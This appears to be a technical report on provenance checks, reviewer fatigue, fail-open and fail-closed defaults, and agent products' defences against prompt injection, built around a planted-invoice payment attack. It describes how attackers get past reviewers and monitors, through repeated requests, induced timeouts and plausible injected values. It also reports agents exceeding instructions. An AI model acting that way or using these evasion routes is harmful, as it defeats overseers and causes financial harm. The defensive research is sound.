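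The line for what is unknown follows another recommendation from Hossain and colleagues, to show where evidence is missing. A confident summary containing an error could lead reviewers to approve a payment they would otherwise have questioned. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a false one.

The distinction between the two kinds of rejection comes from an incident in the interviews. A developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The notice should let someone who rejects a payment to 7731 choose whether the agent may pay 2046 instead or whether nobody should pay the invoice until the supplier has answered the phone.

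The consequence line matters most when the other lines look normal, as with the second payment to the dishonest supplier. The notice should then include the fact that the company has already paid this supplier 4,200 dollars for the same invoice.

A notice like this needs software that can work out the consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately on 120 harmful requests and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the harmful requests, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It also raised five false alerts. Removing the record of which files came from which sources cut detection of history-dependent violations from 86.2% to 60.0%. Gaps in the log cut it to 63.8%.

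The same software could also block requests without showing them to anyone. Blocking reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small language model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, it also prevented 4 of 120 harmless runs from finishing. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending people the ones where evidence is missing. The volunteers' results support this, since even with the best screen they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

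An agent doesn't need to notify the user before every action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can see which files changed instead of guessing from a command what it will do. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted users less. YoloFS still asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, because that can't be undone. A bank transfer can't be undone either, so the invoice needs a hold before it is paid.

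### Does showing the origin help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing provenance. The third screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment added both the file's history and the user's restriction. Harmful approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5%, but either addition could have caused the fall.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports the nearest test. It describes BLIP, a system that finds the passages behind a language model's answer. Eight participants checked answers drawn from documents such as police reports and scientific papers. They saw BLIP's passages, passages from an ordinary search, or no passages. Participants considered BLIP's passages the right length 82% of the time and found those from the ordinary search less useful. Without good passages, they often went back to searching for keywords. They found long passages hard to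 interpret even when the passages contained nothing unnecessary.

This is a reason to keep the origin line short. It is not evidence that the line would stop a bad payment, because the participants judged how useful the passages were and had no actions to approve. The case for the origin line rests mainly on the argument that an account number looks the same whether it came from the directory or from a thief, so a reviewer has little reason to question 7731 without being told its source.

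### A formula for a tired reviewer

No study here followed reviewers for long enough to measure how approval fatigue develops. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a simulation by Aljumaily and two colleagues, uses an assumed formula instead:

```
h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k
```

Here h is the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful call. L is the average number of harmless calls sent to the reviewer per task. k is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker plus the number of calls already sent to the reviewer during the current task.

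A reviewer with no harmless calls to read catches 90% of harmful ones. One harmless call per task lowers this to 63%, and however large L becomes, fatigue from harmless calls alone never takes it below 27%. Each earlier attempt or request reduces the chance by a further 7%. With 0.57 harmless calls per task, the calculation is:

```
no earlier attempts:    0.9 × 0.829 × 1      ≈ 0.75
five earlier attempts:  0.9 × 0.829 × 0.696  ≈ 0.52
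```

Aljumaily and colleagues chose these numbers rather than measuring them, and the human experiments suggest the numbers are optimistic. The 75% is close to what volunteers achieved with the consequence screen but well above the 45% they achieved with a short description. The simulated reviewer also wrongly refuses only 2% of harmless calls, while the volunteers refused 8% to 14%.

### What the simulation found

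The simulation covers 13 tasks, including some in which the agent can change industrial equipment. Its strongest attacker fully controls the agent's model and tries every attack available. Harm is the severity, from 0 to 10, of the worst action carried out in each run, averaged over many runs. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, and changing a machine's settings 9. Actions that score 8 or more count as severe.

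The fixed policy is a set of rules in ordinary code that allows only the calls each task requires. The simulation combined it with review in several ways:

| Defence | Reviews per harmless task | Average harm | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Fixed policy, with review of severe calls | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Fixed policy, with review of severe calls and of tainted calls from severity 3 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0% |
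| The same review, without a fixed policy | 0.60 | 10.00 | 100% |

Reviewing severe calls added nothing, because the policy had already blocked every harmful one. The remaining attacks used permitted actions, such as writing a false statement in a report or adding a malicious link to an email the user wanted to send. A person can sometimes spot a false statement that rules about tools and arguments can't detect. The software used taint to choose which of these ordinary-looking calls to show the reviewer, and the average harm fell by 62%.

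The policy probably looks better in this simulation than it would in a company. Its list of permitted calls is the same list the simulation uses to decide which actions are authorised, so it has no missing or mistaken rules. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, harm rose to 1.62 without review and 0.80 with it.

### Why review fails without a fixed policy

An attacker who controls the agent can keep making harmful requests until the reviewer misses one. If the reviewer's chance of catching a harmful request falls from 75% on the first to 52% on the sixth, as in the formula, the chance of catching all six is only about 6%.

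Reviewers can miss harmful requests even without fatigue. A tireless reviewer who catches 90% of them has only a 7% chance of catching 25 in a row. When Aljumaily and colleagues removed fatigue and the effect of repeated requests from their formula, review without a policy still let a severe action through in 92.6% of runs.

They then capped the number of requests that could reach the reviewer in one task. After that number, the software refused further requests automatically.

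| Cap per task | Runs with a severe action, no policy | Average harm, no policy | Average harm, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 0.24 |
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 0.24 |

A cap of one request per task helps because the attacker has only one chance to get a dangerous request past the reviewer. The cap reduced completion of harmless tasks from 99.5% to 95.4% without a policy, and from 96.9% to 96.4% with one. These drops are small partly because the simulated tasks need only one to three planned calls. An agent with a list of ten payments could have nine refused. A planted instruction could also use up the one request on something pointless, and the software would then refuse the real payment. A company could instead set the cap by type of task, allowing one request for a single invoice and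 ten for a list of ten.

### Choosing what to send to the reviewer

The table gives results for some combinations of the simulation's two severity thresholds, all with the fixed policy in place:

| Review any call from | Review tainted calls from | Reviews per harmless task | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
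| 10 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Harm returns to 0.69 when the threshold for tainted calls rises from 3 to 5, because the false reports have a severity of 3. A company should base this threshold on which actions its fixed policy can't be used to evaluate, even if those actions look minor.

Harm in the table also appears to fall slightly when fewer untainted calls are reviewed, as expected, because in the formula every harmless review tires the reviewer. But the differences are too small to rely on. The set-up in the second row produced average harm between 0.21 and 0.27 in different parts of the simulation, a spread almost as large as the gap between 0.26 and 0.19.

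Taint tracking can also fail, so the simulation varied the share of attacks in which the taint mark survived. With thresholds of 8 and 3, average harm rose gradually:

| Attacks in which taint survives | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.51 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

Even when taint tracking doesn't work at all, the result is no worse than with the fixed policy alone. This changes with a weaker policy that checks arguments but doesn't limit calls to the current task. When reviewers saw every call at severity 8 or higher, severe actions ran in 1.7% of cases whether or not taint tracking worked. When they saw untainted calls only at severity 10, the share rose from 1.5% with perfect taint tracking to 7.7% with none.

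For the invoice agent, this is a reason to keep reviewing very large payments even when all their inputs appear trusted. PACT's mistakes about provenance on real tools suggest that perfect tracking is unlikely.

### What the real-model tests covered

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the tasks with two real language models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence. With the fixed policy in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of attacks, and 1.3% of attacks succeeded. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report about pressure readings.

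These runs support the claim that a fixed policy can contain a model that obeys attackers. They included no human reviewer or taint tracker, so they provide no evidence about review or taint tracking.

A test with the smaller model contradicted another of the simulation's assumptions. The simulated model obeys stronger attacks more often, but the real one obeyed a mild claim about the document's owner in 50% of trials and a supposedly stronger "urgent system notice" in only 4%. The reviewer formula could be wrong in a similar way. It assumes that repeated requests wear people down, but a finance clerk who receives six requests to pay an unknown account might become more suspicious with each one.

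## How much delay does the check add?

A provenance check can delay a payment by anywhere from less than a millisecond to a whole weekend. Recording where data came from takes time at every step of the task. When the agent proposes a consequential call, applying fixed rules, asking a language model and waiting for a person each add to the delay.

### Recording and rules

Storing a label next to an email takes almost no time. Recording provenance becomes slow when it changes how the agent works, as in CaMeL. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, timed runs on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run on average, while Progent, which applies written rules to an ordinary agent's tool calls, took 4.3 seconds. *Agent-Sentry* attributes CaMeL's delay to its repeated calls to language models, so the labels probably add little of it.

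Rules are also fast to apply. ARM, the monitor Chinaei built, evaluates its policy in under a millisecond. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports similar figures for two other rule-based components, one that searches for private text and one that repairs failed tool calls. They averaged 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds over 10,000 calls, with a dummy in place of the language model.

More complicated rules take longer to check. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent's actions against the written instructions for its skills, which are packaged guides to particular jobs. A language model translates the instructions into formal rules, and a solver (a program that tests logical statements) then decides on each action in 0.27 seconds. The whole process takes 4.38 seconds, but translation accounts for 92.5% of that, and a company can store and reuse the translated rules.

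### Asking a model

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that reviews every step an agent takes. The review took 1.57 seconds per step on one Nvidia A40 graphics card, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, took 0.15 seconds on the same card.

Much of this difference probably comes from the length of the answers. Llama Guard generated three tokens on average, enough for "safe" or "unsafe". SAFETY SENTRY generated 78, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user. If the call goes to a person, the longer answer could easily save the reviewer more than the extra 1.4 seconds.

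The model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check. It checked every tool call, an average of 4.22 per AgentDojo task, and so added about 2.5 seconds to each task, or 7.24% of the total time. Kim and colleagues measured a larger increase, 38%, with CausalArmor in their customer-service tests, but such percentages depend heavily on how long the agent takes without a check.

### Waiting for a person

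Volunteers in the experiments on reviewers took between about eight and 39 seconds per decision, but they were already looking at the screen. In a company, the request must first reach somebody. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a separate approval service that identifies who is responsible for a decision. It sends urgent requests by text message or Slack and less urgent ones by email.

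The average delay for each consequential call is:

```
mean delay = t_rule + q × t_model + h × t_person
```

Here q is the share of calls that go to a model, h is the share that go to a person, and the three t values are the times the rules, the model and the person take. The formula leaves out the time for recording, which happens at every step, including steps that only read.

In an invented case, checking the rules takes 1 millisecond per call. The software sends 20% of calls to a model that takes 1.5 seconds and holds 2% for a person who answers after five minutes.

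| Part of the check | Calculation | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| Model | 0.20 × 1.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Person | 0.02 × 300 s | 6 s |
| Total | | About 6.3 s |

Waiting for a person accounts for about 95% of the average delay of 6.3 seconds, but hardly any call has a delay close to that average. If every held call goes through the model first, 80% of calls wait a millisecond, 18% wait about 1.5 seconds and 2% wait five minutes.

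Doubling the model's speed would save 0.15 seconds per call, while halving the number of holds would save three seconds. Using the model more can therefore make sense if it leads to fewer holds. Sending it every call would add 1.2 seconds to the average delay, but reducing holds from 2% to 1.6% would offset that.

Five minutes is also too short an estimate for some holds. If one hold in 100 lasts from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the average delay rises from 6.3 to about 52 seconds.

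### Agent-Sentry

A cascade uses fast checks for familiar tool calls and sends only the unclear ones to a model. Sequeira and colleagues built Agent-Sentry this way for agents that do one kind of work, such as handling email. The system learns from recordings of earlier runs, including some in which an attack succeeded.

Agent-Sentry requires the agent to report, for each tool argument, which earlier results or user request supplied the value and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The software removes these provenance reports before the tool runs.

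The model that writes these reports may itself be following a planted instruction. It could take 7731 from the email and report that it came from the directory. Agent-Sentry therefore looks for the number in the directory entry and in the text of earlier untrusted results. It treats any source it can't identify as untrusted. This comparison works well for copied values but less well for derived ones. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the system still depends partly on the agent's own account.

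Each consequential call then goes through up to three steps:

1. A classifier compares the call with known behaviour. It considers which tools the agent used earlier, how many arguments came from untrusted sources, and whether sensitive values appear in the user's request. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
2. The software compares values such as recipients and account numbers with a list from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources. Otherwise the call goes to the last step.
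3. A language model reads the user's request, the call, and short excerpts from the untrusted text that supplied its values. It then allows or blocks the call.

The classifier has two versions. One is a trained model of 100 small decision trees that estimates the probability that a call is malicious. It allows calls below 33% and blocks those at 66% or above. The other combines 11 hand-written tests into rules, based on which combinations appeared in harmless and malicious calls. If no rule applies, it allows the call, which is risky when the behaviour is new.

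If the agent has paid 2046 every month, the next payment to it will probably pass one of the first two steps. A payment to 7731 would probably reach the language model, which checks for values that come from orders or claims of authority. The model should block the payment if the email contains an instruction to ignore the directory. But it may well allow the payment if 7731 appears where an invoice normally shows the account number. Sequeira and colleagues give a fake invoice of this kind as an example of what it can't reliably stop.

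### How well the cascade works

Sequeira and colleagues used language models to generate 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings of them. They combined these with existing attacks to produce 5,380 recorded runs, which they replayed through Agent-Sentry. They also used 670 runs of the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. The table shows the share of harmless runs in which Agent-Sentry blocked nothing, followed by the share of attacks it blocked.

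| Runs used to build the classifier | Runs used to test it | Trained classifier | Hand-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Other generated runs | 96.4%, 96.8% | 89.3%, 95.3% |
| Generated | Original | 64.4%, 90.9% | 79.1%, 95.0% |
| Original | Other original runs | 69.1%, 91.2% | 87.1%, 93.2% |
| Original | The same original runs | – | 95.1%, 94.3% |

For the third row, the trained classifier's training data also included a tenth of the generated runs, because the original tasks provided only 126 harmless examples.

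The trained classifier did very well on tasks similar to its training tasks, but it interrupted about a third of harmless runs on the original tasks. In many of those tasks, the sensitive details appear only in a file or message, as when the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. Sequeira and colleagues argue that real users usually supply at least one such detail themselves. That may be true, but a user might also say "pay this month's invoice" without giving the account or the amount.

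The figures in the last row appear in the paper's abstract. Sequeira and colleagues built and tested the rules on the same runs to match the coverage that Progent and CaMeL got from their policies. A company should therefore expect results closer to the third row when its agent receives new tasks.

The first two steps took less than 10 milliseconds per run. The language model took 1.2 seconds per call on two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards. An average run contained two consequential calls, so sending both to the model would take 2.4 seconds. With the trained classifier, 3.1% of calls reached the model, which reduced the average to 0.073 seconds per run. With the hand-written tests, 31% reached it, so the average would be about 0.74 seconds. These figures don't include the time the agent spends writing its reports about sources.

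The saving depends on how familiar the agent's work is. In the generated runs, the banking agent sent 1% of its calls to the model, while the shopping agent sent 15%. Ordinary purchases often use details from product pages, which anyone may have written.

On the generated runs, the language model alone performed about as well as the full cascade, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. The main measured benefit of the first two steps is therefore speed. They may also make the system less fragile, because the model's results depended on a carefully tuned prompt. With a plain prompt, it allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

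Sequeira and colleagues compare Agent-Sentry with CaMeL using the scores in the last row and a run time of 4.30 seconds. But their results table lists that time for the trained classifier, which scored 69.1% and 91.2% on these tasks. The version with the higher scores took 5.46 seconds, which is still about a fifth of CaMeL's time. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of harmless runs through.

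Agent-Sentry never waits for a person, so h in the delay formula is zero. Instead, it refuses calls that a reviewer might have approved. A company could hold those calls for review, but that would bring back the longest delay.

### Other ways to save time

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to check only consequential calls, as CausalArmor already does. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through conversation, includes a model-based check that runs only when a call would change something. Two versions of this check added an average of 0.69 and 0.91 model calls per conversation. Since most AgentDojo tasks contain at most one consequential call, limiting StepGuard to these calls would cut its delay from 2.5 seconds per task to about 0.6. The company would have to classify its tools carefully, because a web request that seems only to read data can also send private data out in the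 URL.

Sometimes much of the delay comes from starting the software. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes a tool that sends text from coding agents to a remote security scanner. The scanner took about 0.6 seconds, but the whole check took 2.3 seconds because the tool had to prepare its own code each time. Preparing the code in advance reduced the total to about 0.8 seconds.

Checks can also run in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code does this when several checks apply to one tool call, so the user waits only for the slowest one.

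The software could prepare an action while the check runs. If formatting a payment takes one second and the check takes 1.5 seconds, the check adds only half a second. The preparation must have no outside effects, so the software could fill in the transfer but not send it.

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the model predict a slow tool's result and plan its next step while the tool is still running. If the prediction is wrong, the software discards the plan. A system could treat the provenance check as a slow tool that usually returns "allow", but this would extend a design that is itself only a proposal, and nobody has yet measured how much time it would save.

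An agent can do unrelated work during a hold. Suppose it has ten payments to make and the third needs approval. The remaining seven can go through in the meantime if the hold suspends only the third payment rather than the whole agent. Cheng and Cheng's approval service lets the agent resume when an answer arrives, and Faramesh stores a held action separately, so both designs could support this. The agent must not take steps that depend on the held payment, such as telling the supplier that the money is on its way. A provenance record could help identify those steps. The tests of Faramesh described earlier measured whether holds work, not how much time continuing other work would save.

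### Delayed sending and undo

With delayed sending, an action goes ahead after a set time unless somebody cancels it. For example, every email the agent writes might wait 60 seconds so the user can stop it. The average delay is longer than the 6.3 seconds in the invented case. Nobody has to answer, but the delay gives no protection if nobody is watching. A transfer scheduled for the end of the day would give finance more time to notice 7731, if the bank allows cancellation.

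If the company can undo an action, the agent doesn't have to wait at all, but this works only while the company controls the result. It can restore a deleted draft, for example, but can't take back a secret that an outsider has read. The tests of YoloFS support this approach for files, but they don't show that it would work for messages or money.

Software can also look for problems after the action. Wang and colleagues list audit and recovery among the uses of such inspection. NeuroTaint analyzes finished runs, so it adds no delay before a payment, but a thief may have withdrawn the money by the time it finds the cause.

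### When the check doesn't answer

A check that depends on another computer will sometimes fail to return a result. The company has to decide in advance whether the action should then run (failing open) or stop (failing closed).

Companies can connect Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building business agents, to an outside security service that examines each tool call before it runs. The service receives the user's message, recent chat history, earlier tool results and the proposed arguments. Microsoft tells developers that the service should reply in under one second. If it doesn't reply in time, the agent by default treats the call as allowed. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) described the same rule when the feature appeared in preview that September. Administrators can choose to block the query instead, according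 to Microsoft's set-up guide.

One second is enough time for rule-based checks but not for every model-based check. On the hardware described above, SAFETY SENTRY averaged 1.57 seconds and Agent-Sentry's language model averaged 1.2 seconds, not counting network delay. If a company connected Agent-Sentry to Copilot Studio with the default setting, Agent-Sentry would answer familiar calls within milliseconds and send unclear ones to its language model. The model's answer would often arrive after the deadline, and those calls would run without it.

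A person can't review a payment in a second, so the service has to block the call before asking someone to review it. Microsoft says that a block stops the agent and notifies the user.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also fails open by default. Its users can write scripts, called hooks, that check actions before they run. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the action proceeds if a script crashes or times out, unless the user turns on a setting called `failClosed`. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a script meant to block a command returned badly formatted output, and the command ran. Someone replying in the thread agrees that failing open is "the wrong default" for security checks.

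Failing closed can instead stop the agent from working. Another forum post, *Agent Shell hard-locks*, describes a user who had turned on `failClosed` and whose agent could not run shell commands, sometimes for several minutes, when an editor fault prevented the script from starting. cdot65 chose to fail open to avoid such interruptions, because "security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate". That is reasonable for a tool that scans a programmer's text, but harder to defend when the scan is the only check that could stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment from the company's bank account.

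Suppose the check handles 10,000 calls a month, one of which is an attack, and returns no result for 0.5% of them. Failing open lets those 50 calls run unchecked, with a one in 200 chance that the attack is among them. Failing closed stops about 50 harmless calls. Failing open would look like the better choice if failures were random, but an attacker may be able to cause one, for example by sending a very long invoice that slows the model down.

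The company can use different rules for different tools. A calendar search can run without an answer from the check, while a payment should be held if a second attempt at the check also fails. If failures were independent, trying twice would leave about one unanswered call every four months. But during a long outage, both attempts would fail and every payment would wait for a person.

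## Which products check provenance before acting today?

By late 2026, most agent products decided whether to hold an action based on what it does or where it goes. A few also checked where its inputs came from, mostly in experimental features. The table covers Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI (GitHub's command-line agent), GitHub's agentic workflows (which run automatically on a code repository), and Agent Framework (Microsoft's toolkit for building agents).

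| Product | What leads to a hold or refusal | Does origin matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework with FIDES | Using a restricted tool after reading untrusted or private data | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | Editing files, running commands that change something, opening web addresses | No |
| Copilot CLI with experimental labels | Certain GitHub actions whose labels break a rule | Yes |
| Claude Code in auto mode | An action that a second model considers dangerous or unauthorised | Partly, since many rules ask whether the user named the target |
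| Codex | An action that would leave its sandbox | Only if the reviewer considers it |
| GitHub's agentic workflows | A change that the developer did not declare in advance | Yes, but only when the agent reads |

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework now includes a version of FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues designed. A developer turns it on by adding one configuration object to the agent.

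Integrity is again either trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality has three fixed levels (public, private and `user_identity`) instead of a list of readers. The `user_identity` level covers passwords and personal details.

A developer can label each item that a tool returns, so one inbox search can return a colleague's email as trusted and a stranger's as untrusted. If everything from a tool deserves the same integrity label, the developer can set it once for the tool. For the invoice agent, the code might begin like this:

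```
@tool(additional_properties={"source_integrity": "untrusted"})
async def search_inbox(query): ...

@tool(additional_properties={"source_integrity": "trusted"})
async def look_up_directory(supplier): ...

@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def pay(account, amount, memo): ...
```

The last setting makes FIDES block `pay` whenever the agent's context is untrusted. Another setting, `max_allowed_confidentiality`, limits how private the context may be when a tool runs. A tool that posts public comments would have a limit of `public`.

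By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model. If the developer turns hiding off, the invoice email taints the context and FIDES stops every later payment. With hiding on, the agent can look up 2046 in a trusted context, but the amount still comes from the email. According to the announcement, `accepts_untrusted` refuses a call if any input comes from an untrusted source, so FIDES would probably stop the correct payment too.

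These settings apply to a whole tool, so a developer can't require a trusted account while accepting an untrusted amount, which PACT allows. They could get around this by writing a small tool that reads the invoice, checks that the amount is below the limit and returns only the number, labelled as trusted. FIDES would accept the label because a tool's declared integrity overrides the labels on its inputs. A mistaken declaration would therefore make FIDES treat a stranger's text as trusted.

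The developer also chooses what happens when a call breaks the policy:

| Choice | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | `block_on_violation=True` (the default) | The tool does not run, and the agent receives an error |
| Ask | `approval_on_violation=True` | The user sees the tool's name and the label that caused the stop, and can allow the call |
| Dry run | `enable_policy_enforcement=False` | Every call runs, and the log shows what FIDES would have stopped |

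If the developer turns on both blocking and asking for approval, FIDES asks. Microsoft recommends blocking for production systems in low-trust environments and asking for interactive use. It suggests a dry run when a developer adds FIDES to an existing agent. The approval request gives less detail than the hold notice for the invoice described earlier, because a label can show that the context is untrusted without showing that 7731 came from the email.

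Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports. A stranger submits a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the model follows them, reading the file marks the context as private, and FIDES's confidentiality limit blocks the comment. No other check blocks it in this example, so a planted instruction to post something false, with no private data, would apparently get through unless the developer also set `accepts_untrusted` to false for comments.

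Another risk is that a developer forgets to label a tool. The May announcement said that FIDES treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Documentation from June gives the default as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. The June default does fail closed for integrity, but not for confidentiality. If the developer forgot to label the tool that reads the password file, FIDES could treat the passwords as public and allow the comment.

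As of June, FIDES was experimental and available only in Python. Microsoft lists over-tainting among its limits, though a developer can remove an untrusted report from the context. The quarantined model can answer a question but can't hold a longer exchange. Microsoft gives no attack or false-alarm rates for this version. The AgentDojo results are for the research system, which used its own policies.

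### Origin rules in GitHub's tools

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experiments with similar labels in GitHub's products. GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents read and change repositories, can label text from public repositories as untrusted and public, and text from private ones as trusted and private. According to the code's documentation on pkg.go.dev, the server only attaches labels, and separate software has to enforce them.

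Copilot CLI can check provenance before acting if the user turns on an experimental setting called `FIDES_IFC`. It then keeps one label for the whole context and checks certain GitHub tools against that label. For example, a stranger might open a public issue asking the agent to add information from a private repository. Once the agent has read both the issue and the repository, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting publicly. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private ones, can finish without asking.

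As of June, the setting covered only some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers. Its labels are also imprecise. If an employee copies a customer's email into a private repository, the email is then labeled as trusted.

Microsoft also published a prototype gateway that adds labels to other MCP servers. Its example policy for Teams, Microsoft's chat program, applies two rules much like Kolluri and colleagues' trusted action and permitted flow. If a message fails both, the gateway prompts the user and lists the people who would gain access.

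GitHub's agentic workflows apply an origin rule earlier, when the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists five levels of trust:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| `approved` | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Text from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
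| `none` | Text from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| `blocked` | Text from users the project has blocked |

The developer sets a minimum level. GitHub removes anything below it before the text reaches the model, and logs what it removed. But if the minimum is `approved`, a workflow that sorts bug reports in a public repository won't receive a report from a new user, even if it describes a serious fault.

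GitHub's *Example* for repository maintenance combines this filter, which selects what the agent reads based on who wrote it, with a list of permitted changes. The developer declares every kind of change the workflow may make, and GitHub blocks the rest. There appear to be no public figures on how many attacks these features stop or how much useful text the filter removes.

### Claude Code's auto mode

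Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a second model, called the classifier, which decides whether an action may run. As of November 2026, auto mode is the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.

Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It doesn't receive the tools' output or the agent's explanations of its actions.

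Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that planted instructions arrive through tool results, and that an agent could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't always check provenance. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up.

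In the invoice example, if a company connected a payment tool to Claude Code, the classifier would receive the request to pay the supplier and the proposed payment to 7731, but not the email or the directory entry. It would have no evidence to support a payment to either 7731 or 2046, so it couldn't distinguish the right one from the wrong one.

Many of the classifier's rules use a simple test of origin by checking whether the user named the target. For example, the classifier blocks the agent from changing where code goes unless the user named the new destination. It also blocks the agent from sending out content from a sensitive file in a commit or an issue unless the user named both the file and the destination. This test helps when the user specifies the target, but a request like "pay this month's invoice" doesn't name an account.

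A company could supply some of the missing provenance itself. Claude Code lets a script attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads the note. A script could check the account number against the directory and report whether it matches. The note should not include text copied from the email, because that text could carry a planted instruction to the classifier.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic can also run the classifier on its own servers. If they return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, whereas Copilot Studio lets the action run by default when it gets no verdict.

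### What Anthropic's figures show

The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about the actions that the fast one flagged. Anthropic's first published tests gave these results:

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
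| Leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

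Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the surveys provide, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approve quickly anyway. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The danger was also visible in the command itself, but it would not be visible in a payment to a plausible account number.

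Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, so the modes may not account for the whole difference.

In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding work. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public, and the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement extended beyond the examples it had worked from.

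Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. The table gives the attack success rate for each product with its reviewing model off and on.

| Agent | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the zero is very weak evidence about the classifier. The reviewer in Codex made a much larger difference, cutting successful attacks by about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer after the test. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in a small number of runs that August, an outside researcher got a different attack past auto mode most of the time.

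### Codex and Copilot CLI

Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. Under its `on-request` policy, it asks for approval before an action goes beyond those limits. The stricter `untrusted` policy also makes it ask before running any command outside a trusted set, and `never` turns off approval requests. The `untrusted` policy is based on the command, not on where the data in it came from.

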